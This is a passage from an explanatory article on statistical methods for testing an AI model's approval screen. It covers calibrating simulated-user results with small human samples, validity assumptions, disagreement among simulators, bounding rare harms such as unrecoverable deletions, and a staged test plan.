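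A 13% gain on 200 trials is equivalent to 26 more trials. Each volunteer in Hossain and colleagues' study judged six violations in about 20 minutes, so a team could get the same benefit by recruiting five more people. Calibration is more attractive when participants are scarce or expensive, such as specialists who use the assistant for their work.

### What the correction assumes

The main assumption is that the human sample represents the people and the interface in question. If the 200 trials come from a study like that of Hossain and colleagues, the calibrated rate describes alert volunteers, however many busy office workers the team simulates. A team can reweight its sample to match its customers' ages or jobs, but reweighting can't add a kind of user who is missing from the sample.

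The simulator must also use the same model, prompt and settings in both sets. As in any validation, the team must not have tuned it on the 200 human trials.

The standard errors above treat the trials as independent. If each person contributes six trials, and two decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, then 200 trials carry only as much information as 100 independent ones. The standard error from the human trials alone rises from 3.2 to 4.6 points.

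Finally, the team must estimate the best weight from the same scarce human data. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that with too few trials, this can make the calibrated estimate worse than the human data alone. For normally distributed outcomes, calibration helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.07 for 200 trials and 0.24 for 20. The rule for approvals is more complicated, but the same problem arises when a team wants a separate figure for a small group, such as people who use screen readers. Using the same trials to choose the weight and estimate the rate also tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. To avoid this, the team can split the trials in half, apply the weight from each half to the other, and average the two results.

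### Correcting each design separately

Suppose people approve 30% of violations on design A and 20% on design B, while the simulated user approves 18% and 16%. The simulated user is 12 points too low on A and 4 points too low on B. A team that pooled human trials from both designs to estimate a single correction would add about 8 points to each result. The estimated difference between the designs would stay at 2 points, although the difference among people is 10. Mozer shows that collecting more human data does not reduce this bias, so each design needs a separate correction based on its own human trials.

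Comparing two designs can require a lot of human data. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the rate of unsafe approvals differed by 8.3 percentage points between the log and consequence screens, with 120 decisions about unsafe actions on each. Under the formula from Chen, Guo and Li, a new study would need about 460 independent human trials per design for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. If simulated and human outcomes had a correlation of 0.5 on both designs, it would need about 345.

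### Designs that no one has tested on people

Calibration would save the most if a team could learn the correction on old designs and apply it to a new one. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, work out when this is possible. An A/B test gives people one of two designs at random and compares the results. To replace the people, two conditions must hold:

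- Surrogacy: the simulated outcome captures everything about the design that affects people's behaviour, apart from what the team already knows about the users.
- Comparability: the relationship between simulated and human outcomes is the same for the new test as for the old ones.

Surrogacy could easily fail on the consequence screen, which saves people the work of piecing the history together. If a language model can do that work without difficulty, the simulated user may behave the same way on the log screen and the consequence screen, and no correction of its output can then recover the difference in how people behave on the two screens.

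Persson and colleagues tried the method on 417 real headline tests from the website Upworthy, comparing headlines phrased as questions with others. Questions lowered the share of readers who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. An older model, GPT-4o mini, predicted a drop 39% as large. Flexible statistical corrections, learned from other headline tests, raised the predicted drop to 62–68% of the actual one, and chance could explain the remaining gap. Averaging ten predictions per headline instead of using one also brought the results closer to the human effect.

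A team can partly check surrogacy by testing whether the corrected predictions are right on average for each past design. Failing this test refutes the assumption, but passing it doesn't establish that the correction will work on a new design. Persson and colleagues also derive a limit on the error that arises when the new cases look unlike the old ones. On the headline data, the actual error was tiny, but the limit was 3.30 for a contrast that can't exceed 1, so it ruled nothing out. They conclude that an A/B test on language models is "correct only by assumption", whereas one on people is "correct by design".

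### When several simulators disagree

If several simulators give different answers, some of them must be wrong, and a team can see this without human data. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested whether such disagreement shows which results to check. Six language models answered 60 opinion-survey questions as people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their average with the real survey results. The comparison covered levels (the share of people in each country who chose each answer) and contrasts (the differences between two countries).

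Zerhoudi judged each estimate against an equivalence margin, which is the largest error that still counts as close enough, here 10 points. The 95% interval around the estimated error then leads to one of three verdicts:

- Supported: the whole interval lies within the margin.
- Contradicted: the whole interval lies outside it.
- Unresolved: the interval crosses the edge.

The team has to set the margin independently of the interval. Otherwise, a small human study with a wide interval would make a simulator easier to accept. Suppose a simulated user approves 24% of violations and people approve 30% in 200 trials. The simulator's error is −6 points, with an interval from about −12.4 to 0.4. This interval extends beyond a 10-point margin, so the result is unresolved. If the error stayed the same, the team would need about 500 human trials to support the simulator.

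Zerhoudi found that disagreement among simulators identified invalid contrasts better than invalid levels. The simulators disagreed more about the invalid contrast than the valid one in 87% of pairs (an AUC of 0.87). The figure for levels was 71%, where chance would give 50%.

This check missed much of the error because all six simulators shared it. Shared error accounted for 58% of the total error variance. About two thirds of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out of the contrasts, but the rest remained. Agreement among the simulators cannot reveal either kind of shared error. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) similarly argues that when people or models score conversations with a distorted simulated user, their agreement may show only that they all saw the same distortion.

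Human data exposed some of the shared error. Zerhoudi measured the average error on each answer in seven countries and subtracted it from the simulated levels in the other five, which reduced the typical error there from 19.4 to 12.9 points. Using disagreement alone was less effective. Setting aside the 20% of contrasts with the most disagreement lowered the invalid share of contrasts with a clear verdict only from 63.7% to 54.8%. A team can therefore use disagreement to decide what to test on people first, but not to conclude that the remaining contrasts are valid.

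Running one simulator more often mainly makes its results more repeatable. *SimGym* (2026) simulated A/B tests on 20 online shops and repeated each simulation with identical settings. The two runs agreed on the direction of the effect for about 51% of shops with 50 simulated shoppers and about 73% with 700. Gains in agreement levelled off beyond 500 shoppers. Two runs of the same simulator can also agree on the wrong direction.

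Zerhoudi's result comes from opinion surveys, so it is still a hypothesis that it applies to interfaces. On the approval screen, the designs would take the place of the countries. Less of the error may cancel between designs, because they differ in how much the user has to read and work out, and that is where simulated users are likely to differ most from people.

### Rare harm

Suppose nobody approves an unrecoverable deletion in 300 independent human trials. The true approval rate is then below about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the simulated user never approves one either, the calibrated estimate is zero, with a standard error of zero. That standard error wrongly implies certainty, because the formula estimates uncertainty from variation in the results, and here there is none.

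More simulated runs don't lower the 1% bound, because the 300 human trials are still the only evidence about the gap between the simulated and human rates. If the team knew that the gap was at most 0.2 points, millions of clean simulated runs would lower the bound to about 0.2%. But showing directly that the gap is that small would take about 1,500 clean human trials, which would establish the same bound without the simulator.

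Splitting the event into steps can be more useful. For a deletion to go through, the assistant has to propose it and the user has to approve it. The team can estimate how often the assistant proposes one by running it many times on realistic requests, and needs people only for the second step. If the assistant proposes such a deletion in at most one session in 1,000, and people approve at most 40% of those proposals, the harm occurs in at most one session in 2,500. This estimate requires the 40% limit to hold for people who almost never see such a proposal, and they may be less careful than people in an experiment. Making deletions recoverable for a few days is safer, because it protects users however often they approve them.

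### A test plan for the approval screen

A team with 200 variants of the approval screen could proceed as follows:

1. Find faults. Run simulated users and a model checker on every variant, replay each fault to confirm it, and fix the real ones.
2. Drop weak designs. Rank the variants with several different simulators and discard those that do badly on all of them. Keep a variant if the simulators disagree about it. Take three designs forward, plus one that ranked poorly, since its human results will show whether the ranking was any good.
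3. Fix the margins. Before collecting human data, write down the claim, for example that users approve fewer than 10% of violations, along with the highest acceptable rate of rejected harmless actions. Set the equivalence margin for the simulator as well, and freeze its model and prompt.
4. Run people. Recruit actual office staff and keep violations as rare as they are in practice. With 100 prompts a day and one violation in fifty, 50 people working for two days provide 200 violating trials for one design. The screen should display the actions without carrying them out. Persson and colleagues show that a larger human sample is worth paying for when a wrong release would be costly or when the design is unlike earlier ones.
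5. Calibrate. Run the frozen simulator on the same prompts, correct each design separately, and report the result from people alone next to the calibrated one. If people approve 10 of 200 violations, the upper 95% limit is about 8% if the trials are independent, but nearly 10% if decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.2. If the limit is above the margin, the team needs more people or a better screen.
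6. Monitor after release. Two days of testing can't show what users do after six months, and users won't report silent faults. The company can have reviewers check a random sample of approved actions, and can occasionally show a harmless test violation to users who have agreed to this. These results also provide fresh human data for the correction, which the team has to estimate again whenever the assistant, the screen or the model behind the simulated user changes.
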